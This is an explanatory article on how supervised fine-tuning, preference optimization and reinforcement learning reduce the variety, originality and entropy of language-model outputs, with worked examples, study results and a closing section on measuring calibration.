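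Embedding distance measures how much responses differ in meaning. The distance between two responses is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The average over all pairs is near 0 if the responses are very similar and near 1 if they are unrelated.

A classifier measures logical disagreement between two texts by estimating whether each implies or contradicts the other. The score is 0 if the texts imply each other, 1 if neither implies or contradicts the other, and 2 if they contradict each other.

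These measures can rank the same texts very differently, as two invented pairs of sentences illustrate.

| Pair | Shared wording | Embedding distance | Logical disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The king died" / "The monarch passed away" | Little | Small | Near 0 |
| "The king died" / "The king survived" | A lot | Probably small | Near 2 |

A fourth measure, the effective number of outputs, is the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy as the model's outputs. Suppose a model names one city 91% of the time and each of nine others 1% of the time. The entropy is 0.50 nats, so the effective number of cities is e^0.50, or about 1.65, even though the model names ten.

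Stories are rarely identical, so Karouzos and colleagues used a version called the Vendi score, which is based on how similar each pair of responses is. To calculate it, they divide the table of similarities by the number of responses, find the eigenvalues of the result (which add up to 1, as probabilities do) and raise e to the power of their entropy. For sixteen stories, the score ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 16 if they are completely unrelated.

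This score fell to about 2.6 for the Olmo 3 stories, but that doesn't mean the tuned model knew only two or three plots. If sixteen stories had different plots but every pair had a cosine similarity of 0.8, the largest eigenvalue would be 0.81, the other fifteen would be 0.0125 each, and the score would be 2.7.

The measures also move in opposite directions on the Olmo 3 stories. The Think models, unlike the Instruct models, write out their reasoning before answering. Karouzos and colleagues removed this reasoning before measuring anything.

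| Measure, for stories | Base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Embedding distance | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Effective number (Vendi score) | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Logical disagreement | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.02 |

Tuning made the wording much more varied but the meanings much less varied. The two measures of meaning aren't independent, because both use the same similarities. The logical score fell only slightly, but it is hard to interpret for stories. Its classifier was trained on single sentences, so the researchers compared each sentence in one story with the sentence in the same position in another. Two versions of the same plot could therefore count as contradictory just because one opens at dawn and the other at dusk.

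### Which stage removes the variety?

In 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues published an influential early comparison of models with seven billion parameters. The models' summaries were less varied in both wording and meaning after reinforcement learning from human feedback than after supervised fine-tuning alone. But according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, they found no meaningful difference in variety when the models followed general instructions.

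Karouzos and colleagues could separate the stages of tuning more finely because the developers of Olmo 3 had released a checkpoint after each one. They compared thirteen models of seven billion parameters. Seven were the base model, three Think models and three Instruct models, with each set of three containing one model from each stage of tuning. The other six, called RL-Zero, had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or more general tasks. Each model gave sixteen responses per prompt on fifteen tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about values. Most tasks had about 500 prompts.

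The table gives the embedding distance that remained after each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Line | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | No such stage | No such stage | 93% |

The Instruct line's supervised stage started from the Think model that had already lost 62% of its variety, rather than from the base model. Training on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources restored some of that variety, but DPO then removed nearly all of the gain.

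The source of the examples probably matters a great deal. The Think model learned to imitate 2.3 million responses from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Karouzos and colleagues attribute its large loss of variety to this narrow source. This is plausible, since a model that imitates two teachers well will write like them, but they did not run a comparison varying only the number of teachers.

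So a comparison between a base model and a finished chatbot can't show that preference optimization made the chatbot repetitive. But the small loss of 4 points in the Think line doesn't show that preference optimization has little effect on variety, because little variety remained before DPO. In the Instruct line, DPO removed more than a third of what remained. The two lines also used somewhat different preference pairs, so the starting model may not explain the whole difference between 4 and 23 points. DPO didn't always reduce variety. On a set of school mathematics problems, it raised the Instruct model's embedding distance from 0.105 to 0.141, before reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.078.

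The 93% average for RL-Zero is only limited evidence in favor of reinforcement learning, because these models had also changed less. A judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, and they solved 50 to 61% of the school mathematics problems on the first attempt, against 56% for the base model. The average also includes some large losses. For example, the version with general rewards lost about half of its variety on a set of open-ended instructions.

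In a different family of models, preference optimization accounts for a larger share of the loss. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested Llama 3.1 and several tuned versions of it on games in which predictable players are at a disadvantage. In hide and seek, the model chose among seven hiding places, and an opponent that knew its probabilities searched the most likely one. In rock paper scissors, the opponent played whatever would beat the model's most likely move. The scores are the percentage of rounds the model won minus the percentage it lost.

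| Player | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 71 | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| Base model | 34 | 51 | −22 | −15 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −18 | 6 | −25 | −21 |
| After DPO | −50 | −30 | −35 | −34 |

DPO accounts for roughly 40% of the total decline in hide and seek and about 70% in rock paper scissors. These games measure how predictable a single choice is, so the percentages may not apply to stories or summaries.

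West and Potts also asked models for ten random whole numbers in a row, each from 0 to 10. The tuned models' lists most often had no repeats, while lists from the base model and a true random generator most often had three. Avoiding repeats spreads the numbers out, so a list can look more varied even though the process that produced it is less random. Three of the four large tuned models used the eleven numbers more evenly than the base model did.

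#### Reasoning and temperature

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether reasoning before answering makes the Think models so uniform by having them answer without it. They conclude that variety did not recover, and their figures support this for most tasks, but not for summaries. For summaries of one set of Reddit posts, the embedding distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Much of the regained variety may have been of little use, however, because summaries got much worse without reasoning, at least on the set of news articles for which the paper reports the loss.

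The sampling temperature also affects the comparison. A higher temperature makes less likely words more common. All the Olmo 3 models ran at 0.6, but the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0, and the gap between the base and tuned models might have been wider at that setting. Raising a tuned model's temperature doesn't easily restore the lost variety. Banayeeanzade and colleagues studied 14 models and found that acceptable next words were scattered among unacceptable ones far down the model's ranking, so a higher temperature makes both kinds more common.

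### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas?

Losing some of this variety does no harm. There are many ways to get a sum wrong, so a model that stops making mistakes will give more uniform answers.

Karouzos and colleagues separated real narrowing from the removal of errors on six tasks where a program could check the answers. They measured embedding distance among all sixteen responses and again among only the correct ones. For example, if tuning lowered the distance from 0.20 to 0.10 for all responses and from 0.15 to 0.09 for correct ones, the drop of 0.06 among correct answers would be 60% of the total drop of 0.10. That 60% would be real narrowing, and the other 40% would come from the removal of errors.

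| Task | Share of the drop that is real narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following instructions with checkable constraints | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| Basic Python problems (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | Under 10% |

The comparison is imperfect. Measuring the distance between a model's correct responses requires at least two to the same prompt, so the base model's figure may come from easier prompts.

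A model with less variety among its correct answers may gain less from voting, in which people ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. On the school mathematics problems, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by only 0.4. Most of that difference is a ceiling effect, since the Think model already got 93% right on the first attempt. Algebra offers a fairer comparison, because an RL-Zero model and a Think model answering without reasoning both scored about 49% before voting. The RL-Zero model had twice as much variety among its correct answers and gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for the Think model.

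#### Counting only good outputs

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that variety matters little without quality, since random text is as varied as text can be. They tested models from the Llama and Tulu families on 108 deliberately vague programming tasks. Each task described the input, such as a list of groups of four numbers, but let the model decide what to compute. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. They counted two valid programs as the same if their outputs matched on every test input.

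By this standard, preference-tuned models produced more variety than base models or models with supervised fine-tuning alone. But among the valid programs alone, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more. An invented example shows how both can be true.

| Model | Programs written | Valid | Valid and different | Different, as a share of all | Different, as a share of valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
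| Supervised fine-tuning only | 32 | 12 | 10 | 31% | 83% |
| Preference-tuned | 32 | 24 | 15 | 47% | 63% |

With 32 attempts, a user gets more usable ideas from the second model, but they might do better with the first if they can run either model for as long as they like and discard the failures.

Models trained with reinforcement learning had a clear advantage over supervised fine-tuning, but the advantage of DPO models was not statistically significant on the programming tasks. The published scoring formula is also more generous than its description suggests, because it compares programs in pairs and counts a valid program and an invalid one as different. A model whose valid programs were all identical would still score about 50% if half of its programs were invalid.

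For stories, a judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, rated quality and similarity from 0 to 1. A pair's score was the product of the two quality ratings and the dissimilarity (1 minus the similarity). Two excellent stories (0.9 each) with a similarity of 0.6 score 0.32, while two mediocre ones (0.5 each) with a similarity of 0.2 score 0.20. The preference-tuned models' stories were far less varied than those of the other models before this adjustment for quality but scored higher after it, a result that depends on how well the judge model rates stories.

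#### Too much variety

Some tasks call for a particular amount of variety rather than as much as possible. If a model is standing in for survey respondents, for instance, its answers should vary as much as people's answers do. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* therefore divides the average similarity between two model responses by that between two human responses. A ratio of 1 means that the model's responses are as varied as people's, and a ratio of 2 means that the model offers half as many effective choices as people do.

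Of four small models from Google and Qwen, three were too uniform on survey questions, with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. On programming problems, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model was more varied than human programmers. The paper calls these "base models", but all four had already been instruction-tuned, so the programming result shows that tuned models are not always too uniform. Some of the excess variety may again be errors, because the human programs were all accepted solutions, while the models' programs only had to be readable as code.

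### Is a single work less creative?

Creativity in single works has to be measured separately from variety, because a model could write a thousand different poems without an original line in any of them. There is less evidence on creativity than on variety.

West and Potts asked the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model and two tuned versions of it for four-line poems about everyday subjects. They held a contest on each of four subjects (coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones), with five poems from each model. People compared the poems in pairs and judged originality, pleasantness and overall preference in separate tasks. The table shows which model wrote the winning poem.

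| Model | Most original | Most pleasant | Most preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta's tuned version | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The base model's coffee poem opens with "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine" and goes on to neurotransmitters. Tulu's has a rich aroma filling the air.

If the three models were equally original, the base model would have only about a 1 in 81 chance of winning all four originality contests. But the most original poem wins each contest, so a model whose poems vary widely in originality is more likely to win even if its typical poem is no more original than the other models'. The rankings were also rough, since each poem appeared in only about eight comparisons.

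Across the poems, originality had almost no correlation with preference (−0.08), while pleasantness had a moderate one (0.34). Under the covariance rule, a reward based on these preferences would make poems more pleasant and leave their originality nearly unchanged. However, the rule applies to covariance among a single model's responses, and these correlations combine poems from three models. The base model's poems ranked first for originality but had the lowest median rank for preference, which lowers the overall correlation. Among the poems of any single model, people may well have preferred the more original ones.

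Evidence on stories is stronger for quality than for originality. GPT-4.1 mini, the judge, nearly always preferred the tuned Olmo 3 stories to the base model's, but Karouzos and colleagues warn about the limits of such judges for creative work. The base model was also easy to beat, because a model that only continues text may not write a story on request at all. The result shows that tuning produced better stories by the judge's standards, but not whether a typical tuned story contains a fresher idea.

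Studies of people who write with AI have found a similar loss of variety. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported in 2024 that help from AI raised readers' ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. A reader would notice the similarity only when comparing several stories, as an editor does when choosing them for an anthology. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found that essays people wrote with a model tuned on human feedback were less diverse than those written with a base model.

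### Do different companies' models give the same answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that when one model keeps giving similar answers, switching to another company's model adds less variety than one might hope. They gave 100 open-ended requests from real conversations to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25 of the models, with 50 responses per model to each request.

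Responses from the same model had an average embedding similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, made by competing companies in different countries, had a similarity of 0.81. Both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models, made by the same company, produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

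The similarity figures are far higher than those for responses to unrelated requests, which were between 0.1 and 0.2. Some of that gap is expected, because two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, even when their ideas differ. For a better comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used responses that Jiang and colleagues had supplied and paired answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest of the averages between models.

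Some convergence remains after this correction. Of the pairs with different ideas, 20% or 32% had a similarity above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. In the original study, 61% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety.

#### The river of time

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters of responses, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had another language model label what each response compared time to.

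| Comparison | Newer models | Models from the original study |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| Weaver | 13.6% | 3.3% |

(Responses can contain several comparisons, so the percentages add up to more than 100.)

Schaeffer and colleagues object that the responses contain one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, not two clusters. They are right, but this hardly makes the models look more inventive. Many of the rare metaphors came from five models that tended to offer several in one response. Among the 617 responses that gave only one, 85% used the river, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86, fewer than two equal clusters would give.

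Responses about time were also unusually repetitive. Across twelve subjects, including love, silence and the internet, the most common idea accounted for an average of 48% of the responses that the labelling model could classify. The average similarity between responses from the same newer model was 0.805, close to the original study's figure, although the two studies used different models and requests.

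A river is a very old metaphor for time, so people might choose it nearly as often as models do. Neither study measured how varied human answers to the same requests are. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants, but they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models and did not use them as a baseline.

#### Differences that remain

Models keep some habits of their own. Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 responses to each request and picked out the 50 most similar to each other, which came from about eight different models on average. That number would be 1 if no model's responses resembled another's, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote a response. Models also differ in style. *Beyond "AI Language"* found safety disclaimers in 46% of Claude 4.5 Haiku's answers and 0.2% of GPT-5.4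 Mini's.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found that the most varied model depends on the request. They asked 18 open models to list as many valid answers as possible, then scored each model on the total quality of its distinct answers, as a percentage of the highest possible total. On requests from real conversations, the best single model scored 23.8%. That model, a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, gave many different answers of below-average quality. Picking the best model for each request in hindsight raised the score to 33.0%.

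Picking the highest of 18 scores in hindsight inflates that figure, because the highest score will be partly luck. A program that chose a model using only the request reached 26.3%, so at least some of the differences between models are predictable.

Researchers don't yet know how much preference optimization contributes to the similarity between different companies' models. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may use overlapping data or train on text that other models wrote, but they could not check this for models whose training data is secret. To find out, researchers would need to track several companies' models through each stage of tuning, as Karouzos and colleagues did for Olmo 3, but most companies don't release the intermediate versions.

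## Why does selection reduce variety?

Selective breeding can reduce the genetic variation it depends on. In 1971 the geneticist Michael Bulmer showed that selection lowers a trait's genetic variance within one generation, even if so many genes affect the trait that no variant becomes noticeably more common. Suppose a breeder keeps the top half of a herd. An animal with a very good variant of one gene can be selected despite having poorer variants of others. Good variants therefore occur together less often among the selected animals than they would by chance, and the effects of good and poor variants partly cancel. With a heritability of 0.5, genetic variance in the next generation is about 16% lower. This reduction, called the Bulmer effect, is temporary because genes reshuffle and restore the variance once selection stops.

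A gene with two variants contributes to a trait's variance in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the frequency of one variant. That product is 0.25 when both are equally common, 0.09 when one reaches 90%, and zero at fixation, when every animal carries the same one. After that, the breeder can regain variation in that gene only by waiting for a mutation or buying animals from another herd.

### Selection that keeps the spread

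Selection doesn't have to narrow a population. Suppose the rewards of a model's responses to a prompt follow a bell curve with mean m and variance v, so the density is proportional to exp(−(r − m)²/2v). KL-penalized training multiplies this density by exp(λr). Completing the square gives another bell curve, with mean m + λv and the same variance v. If the mean is 5 and the variance is 1, training at λ = 2 raises the mean to 7 and leaves the variance at 1. Keeping only the top half of the original curve would instead remove 64% of the variance.

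The spread persists because a bell curve has no highest value, so there is always a better response to select. In practice, the supply of better responses runs out. At λ = 5 the new mean would be 10, and only one starting response in 3.5 million scores that high. A training run that samples 16 responses per prompt will very rarely produce one.

### How fast entropy changes

Policy entropy is H = −Σπ log π, with the sum over all responses to a prompt. When λ increases slightly, each probability changes at the rate π(r − r̄), as in the derivation for traits. Differentiating H gives

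dH/dλ = −Σπ(r − r̄)(log π + 1) = −Cov(log π, r)

The 1 drops out because the changes in probability add up to zero. So entropy falls when high-scoring responses are already likely and rises when they are unlikely. If a model gives a bad response 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time, selection first raises its entropy from 0.33 to 0.69 nats, the point at which the two are equally likely, and then lowers it as the good response becomes more likely.

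At the KL-penalized optimum, log π equals log π₀ + λr minus a constant. Substituting this splits the rate in two:

dH/dλ = −Cov(log π₀, r) − λVar(r)

The first part is a correlated response in which the trait is how likely a text was under the starting policy. If reward rises with that trait, selection moves the policy towards text that was already common. The second part is the direct effect of shifting probability to the texts that score best. It lowers entropy whenever rewards differ, regardless of which texts the starting policy made likely.

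In the bell-curve case, the first part adds exactly as much entropy as the second part removes. As selection proceeds, the better responses are the ones that were rarer to begin with, so the first covariance becomes −λv.

Unlike a trait such as length, entropy also has a transmission term in the Price equation. This term is zero for a very small step. Over a longer move from π₀ to π_λ, it equals −KL(π_λ ‖ π₀), which is also the total of the second part over that move. The concentration therefore lowers entropy by KL(π_λ ‖ π₀) nats.

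### The four responses again

In the earlier example, a judge gave 1 point to the safe responses A (plain, 40%) and B (original, 10%) and 0 points to the unsafe responses C (plain, 20%) and D (original, 30%).

| λ | Entropy (nats) | Lost because reward favours likely text | Lost through concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.280 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.129 | 0.040 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.886 | 0.066 | 0.328 |
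| Limit for large λ | 0.500 | 0.086 | 0.693 |

The covariance between reward and log π₀ in the starting policy is 0.043, so a forecast based on it alone would have entropy fall by 0.043 nats at λ = 1. Entropy actually falls by 0.151 nats. The forecast misses most of the fall because the concentration term starts at zero and grows with λ. Forecasting entropy from the starting policy requires the variance of the reward as well as the covariance. For average originality, the same kind of forecast was off by less than a tenth of the change.

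The odds between A and B don't change, nor do the odds between C and D. Entropy falls only because the policy moves from a mixture of safe and unsafe responses towards safe ones. If training followed the exponential formula and a program marked answers right or wrong, a model would lose its mistakes and keep the full variety of its correct answers.

### Tests on reasoning models

Most of the tests have used models trained on mathematics and programming, where a program checks the answers. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with between half a billion and 32 billion parameters, with no KL penalty by default. They tracked the average entropy of the next token. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

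Their explanation has two steps. A language model gives every possible next token a raw number, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The first step is

change in entropy ≈ −Cov(log π, change in logit)

The second step predicts the change in logits from the advantage, which is how much better a response scored than the average for its prompt. Under the natural gradient, a token's logit changes by the learning rate times its advantage, which gives −Cov(log π, r) again. Under ordinary gradient ascent, the change is also multiplied by the token's current probability. Both versions assume that every token has its own adjustable logit in every context.

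Cui and colleagues checked the version for ordinary gradient ascent on a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, treating each whole response as a single choice. Their plot shows that the curves for the two sides have similar shapes, which is weaker than the exact match they report. The covariance was large early in training, when entropy fell quickly, and stayed positive afterwards. It was also larger for easy prompts, where the answers to which the model assigns high probability are usually right.

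Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found much less agreement. They recorded both versions of the covariance in five GRPO runs of a Qwen mathematics model, and the rank correlations with the change in entropy were generally small. They suspect the optimizer is the reason, because the theory assumes plain gradient descent and they used AdamW, a variant of Adam. They didn't test this by changing the optimizer.

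In a later study, *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) compared saved checkpoints of two Qwen models trained with six methods. Their formula got the direction of the change right in 42 of 44 cases and explained 94% of the variation in its size (R² = 0.937), with a typical error of about 13%. But they used only the first step, and they measured the change in the logits instead of predicting it from the advantages, so the measurement already included the effects of the optimizer and the shared parameters.

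So the two results don't conflict. The first step is close to an identity, and Yu and colleagues show that it still holds across the distance between checkpoints. The step from reward to logits fails, and a forecast needs that step. AdamW may explain the failure, but so may shared parameters, which violate the same assumption, or the noise in changes over a single update.

#### Changing the training

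Jin and colleagues provide stronger evidence about causes, because they varied the training and kept the model and data the same. The model's entropy was 0.37 per token before training.

| Training | Final entropy per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.018 |
| Only tokens from responses with average or better scores | 0.015 |
| Only tokens from responses with average or worse scores | 0.884 |
| Ignoring a few tokens with high covariance | 0.209 |
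| Ignoring as many tokens at random from above-average responses | 0.058 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 0.539 |

Rewarding good responses reduces entropy. A model mostly samples tokens that are already likely, so rewarding them concentrates the policy further, while penalizing them spreads probability over the alternatives. In a Llama model, entropy collapsed when training used ordinary GRPO or only good responses, and ended far higher when it used only bad responses.

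The experiments in the fourth and fifth rows test the covariance more directly. Cui and colleagues had found that it averaged 5.65 for the top 0.02% of tokens, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Ignoring some of those high-covariance tokens preserved more entropy than ignoring the same proportion of rewarded tokens at random, as expected if updates on high-covariance tokens reduce entropy more than others do. However, each figure comes from one run.

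The last row concerns GRPO's limit on how much a token's probability can rise. To keep updates small, GRPO stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by 20% since the model generated the batch. A token at 1% can then reach only about 1.2%, while one at 80% can reach 96%. With the same rewards and prompts, raising the limit to 28% made the model's entropy increase during training. A large part of the collapse in these runs therefore came from the algorithm's settings.

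Entropy can also rise without any such adjustment. In the agents that Li and colleagues trained, entropy repeatedly rose sharply and fell back. They explain this with the same covariance, but with the opposite sign. Training suppressed highly likely successes along with similar failures, so the distribution flattened. The attempts then became more varied and interfered with each other less, so entropy fell until the attempts were similar enough for the cycle to restart.

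#### Is lost entropy the price of accuracy?

Cui and colleagues found that accuracy followed the curve

accuracy = b − a exp(H)

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. The term exp(H) is the effective number of choices per token, so accuracy rose in proportion as that number fell. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. If the curve described a law, a model with no entropy left could not improve beyond b − a.

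The trade-off between entropy and accuracy seems to be specific to one way of training. When Jin and colleagues added a bonus that kept entropy near its original level, average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 45.4%, compared with 45.0% for ordinary GRPO. Cui and colleagues' method of restraining high-covariance tokens raised accuracy by 2 points in a seven-billion-parameter model and 6.4 points in a larger one while keeping entropy higher. They also noted that other researchers had seen different patterns.

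A model can lose much of its entropy and still keep most of its ideas. Yu and colleagues grouped correct solutions by mathematical method and calculated the effective number of methods. Training reduced this number in every model, but only to between 84% and almost 100% of the base model's. One training method drove token entropy close to zero and still kept about 85%. Token entropy was also higher in failed solutions than in correct ones, so some of the lost entropy came from producing fewer failed solutions.

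The loss of methods is modest, and each figure comes from a single run, but the exponential formula predicts no loss among equally rewarded answers. Two papers look for the cause of collapse in the objective.

### Is the objective to blame?

GX-Chen and colleagues argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) that the usual settings make the optimum itself narrow, so a better optimizer wouldn't help. The argument follows from the odds between two responses at the optimum:

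π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × exp((r_A − r_B)/τ)

A small KL coefficient turns a slight advantage in reward into near certainty. When the coefficient τ is 0.01, a reward lead of 0.1 points multiplies the odds of one response over another by about 22,000. Equal rewards leave the starting odds unchanged, so a correct method that was a thousand times rarer than another stays a thousand times rarer.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) seems to prove the opposite. It starts from the same optimum. An exponential is never zero, so any response that was possible under the starting policy stays possible for every τ above zero. The paper concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse.

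The proof is correct, but it rules out only probabilities of exactly zero, which an ordinary language model doesn't produce even without a penalty. In the four-response example at λ = 10, the two unsafe responses together have a probability of one in 22,000, which is above zero but too small to matter to anyone using the model. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that the policy concentrates on the best responses as τ approaches zero. Variety depends on how large τ is compared with the differences in reward.

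A response can also become so rare that it is effectively lost. If it never appears in the samples, training can't reinforce it directly, however well it would score. It can come back only if training on other responses happens to make it more likely.

Both arguments also describe an objective that many training runs don't quite optimize. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines how software estimates the KL penalty from samples. GRPO usually adds the estimate directly to the training loss, which gives a gradient that differs systematically from that of the true penalty. If a simpler estimate is added to the loss instead, its gradient averages zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the model. The main experiments on entropy described above used no penalty.

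#### A popularity bonus

Without a penalty, training maximizes the average reward alone. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show how this can favour one of two equally good outcomes. If each outcome has its own logit and training follows the gradient in tiny steps, the odds between outcomes i and j change at the rate

d log(pᵢ/pⱼ)/dt = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

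where p is an outcome's probability and a its advantage. If the advantages are equal and positive, the more common outcome still gains on the other, because the model samples it more often and so reinforces it more often.

In the four-response example, A and B both score 1 point, but A starts out four times as likely, so its logit initially rises four times as fast. Solving the equations gives the odds of A over B at any level of safety.

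| Share of safe responses | Odds under exponential reweighting | Odds under gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 73% | 4 to 1 | 6.9 to 1 |
| 99% | 4 to 1 | 67 to 1 |

When the model is 99% safe, the probability of the response that is both safe and original has dropped from 10% to about 1.4%. Exponential reweighting would have raised it to nearly 20%. This could explain why reasoning models lose correct methods even though every correct answer earns the same reward.

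Sinha and colleagues' own equation doesn't support their further claim that collapse is inevitable, whatever the optimizer or the penalty. Under the natural gradient, the factor p disappears and the odds change at the rate aᵢ − aⱼ, which is zero for equal rewards. A KL penalty changes the objective to one whose optimum keeps the starting odds. The effect also weakens as training succeeds, because advantages shrink towards zero when nearly every response is good. Their result describes gradient ascent on the average reward with separate logits, which real training resembles only loosely.

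The proposed remedy divides each reward by the outcome's probability, estimated from its share of the sampled group. This cancels the popularity bonus, so the policy settles on giving each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. A and B would each end up with 50%.

One test used a small Gemma model and puzzles with many valid solutions, and measured the share of those solutions the trained model could find.

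| Puzzle | GRPO | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 32% | 90% |
| Logical expressions | 10% | 61% |

The improvement is large, and the figures are averages over five runs. But the improvement is weaker evidence for the diagnosis, since giving extra reward for rare solutions should increase variety whatever had reduced it. A grid experiment fits the diagnosis better. Two destinations earned the same reward, but 35 routes led to one and only 7 to the other. Under GRPO, the model found both early on but ended up going almost exclusively to the one with 35 routes.

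### From checked answers to preferences

All of these training experiments used rewards that a program could compute, so applying their results to preference training requires some inference. The entropy formula still applies, because its derivation doesn't depend on the source of the reward. DPO has the same optimum as KL-penalized reinforcement learning, so the formula also applies to DPO's optimal policy, though not necessarily to the policies it produces during training.

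The two parts may differ considerably in size. A program that marks answers right or wrong produces many ties, and its reward stops varying once every answer is right. A reward model almost never gives two responses the same score. If response A started out four times as likely as response B, and the reward model gave A 1 point and B 0.9, the optimal policy would make A about 11 times as likely as B at λ = 10 and nearly 600 times as likely at λ = 50. Preference rewards can therefore keep narrowing a policy after all its responses have become acceptable. However, developers keep a KL penalty more often in preference training than in training on right-or-wrong rewards, and the penalty limits λ.

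Human raters appear to prefer typical text, which would increase the covariance between reward and log π₀. If the reward includes a bonus of α log π₀, this covariance grows by αVar(log π₀). Among equally useful responses, the optimum raises each starting probability to the power 1 + αλ and rescales. The estimate from human ratings corresponds to an α of about 0.003 for 200-token responses, so at λ = 100 the power is 1.3 and odds of 4 to 1 become about 6 to 1. The effect would be much larger for long responses whose log probabilities differ by many nats.

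Jin and colleagues' finding about penalties may not apply to DPO. In their runs, lowering the probability of bad responses preserved entropy because the model had just generated those responses, so most of them were already probable. DPO often uses pairs that another model wrote, which can include responses that are improbable for the model being trained. Lowering the probability of such a response further can reduce entropy, as in the squeezing example, where penalizing a rare word made the most common word more dominant.

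The inverse-probability correction is the hardest to transfer. Only the differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful, but a policy proportional to reward also depends on where zero is. Scores of 1 and 0 would give the better response all the probability, while scores of 11 and 10, which represent the same preference, would give it 52%. The correction also requires counting how often each outcome occurs. In a group of 16 stories, no two are identical, so each has a frequency of one sixteenth and the correction changes nothing unless someone first decides which stories count as the same.

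## Does preference training damage calibration?

When a policy concentrates on fewer responses, it gives each of them a higher probability. Researchers often treat those probabilities as the model's confidence, so a loss of variety can also mean overconfidence, unless accuracy rises as much. The usual source for the claim that preference training causes overconfidence is OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which documented how RLHF changed the model's calibration. Few developers have published such results since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers testing open models.

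### Measuring calibration

A model's confidence can show in its token probabilities, its words or its behaviour. On a multiple-choice question, the token probability is the probability the model assigns to an answer such as "B" just before it answers. The model can also write that it is 80% sure, or show doubt by hedging or declining to answer. These signals can disagree, as when a model assigns "B" a probability of 99% but writes that it is 70% sure. Most users see only the written answer.

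To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers first group the answers by confidence, as in this invented set of 100.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 15 points |
| 75% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 5 points |
| 55% | 20 | 11 (55%) | 0 |

Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 9 points, or an ECE of 0.09.

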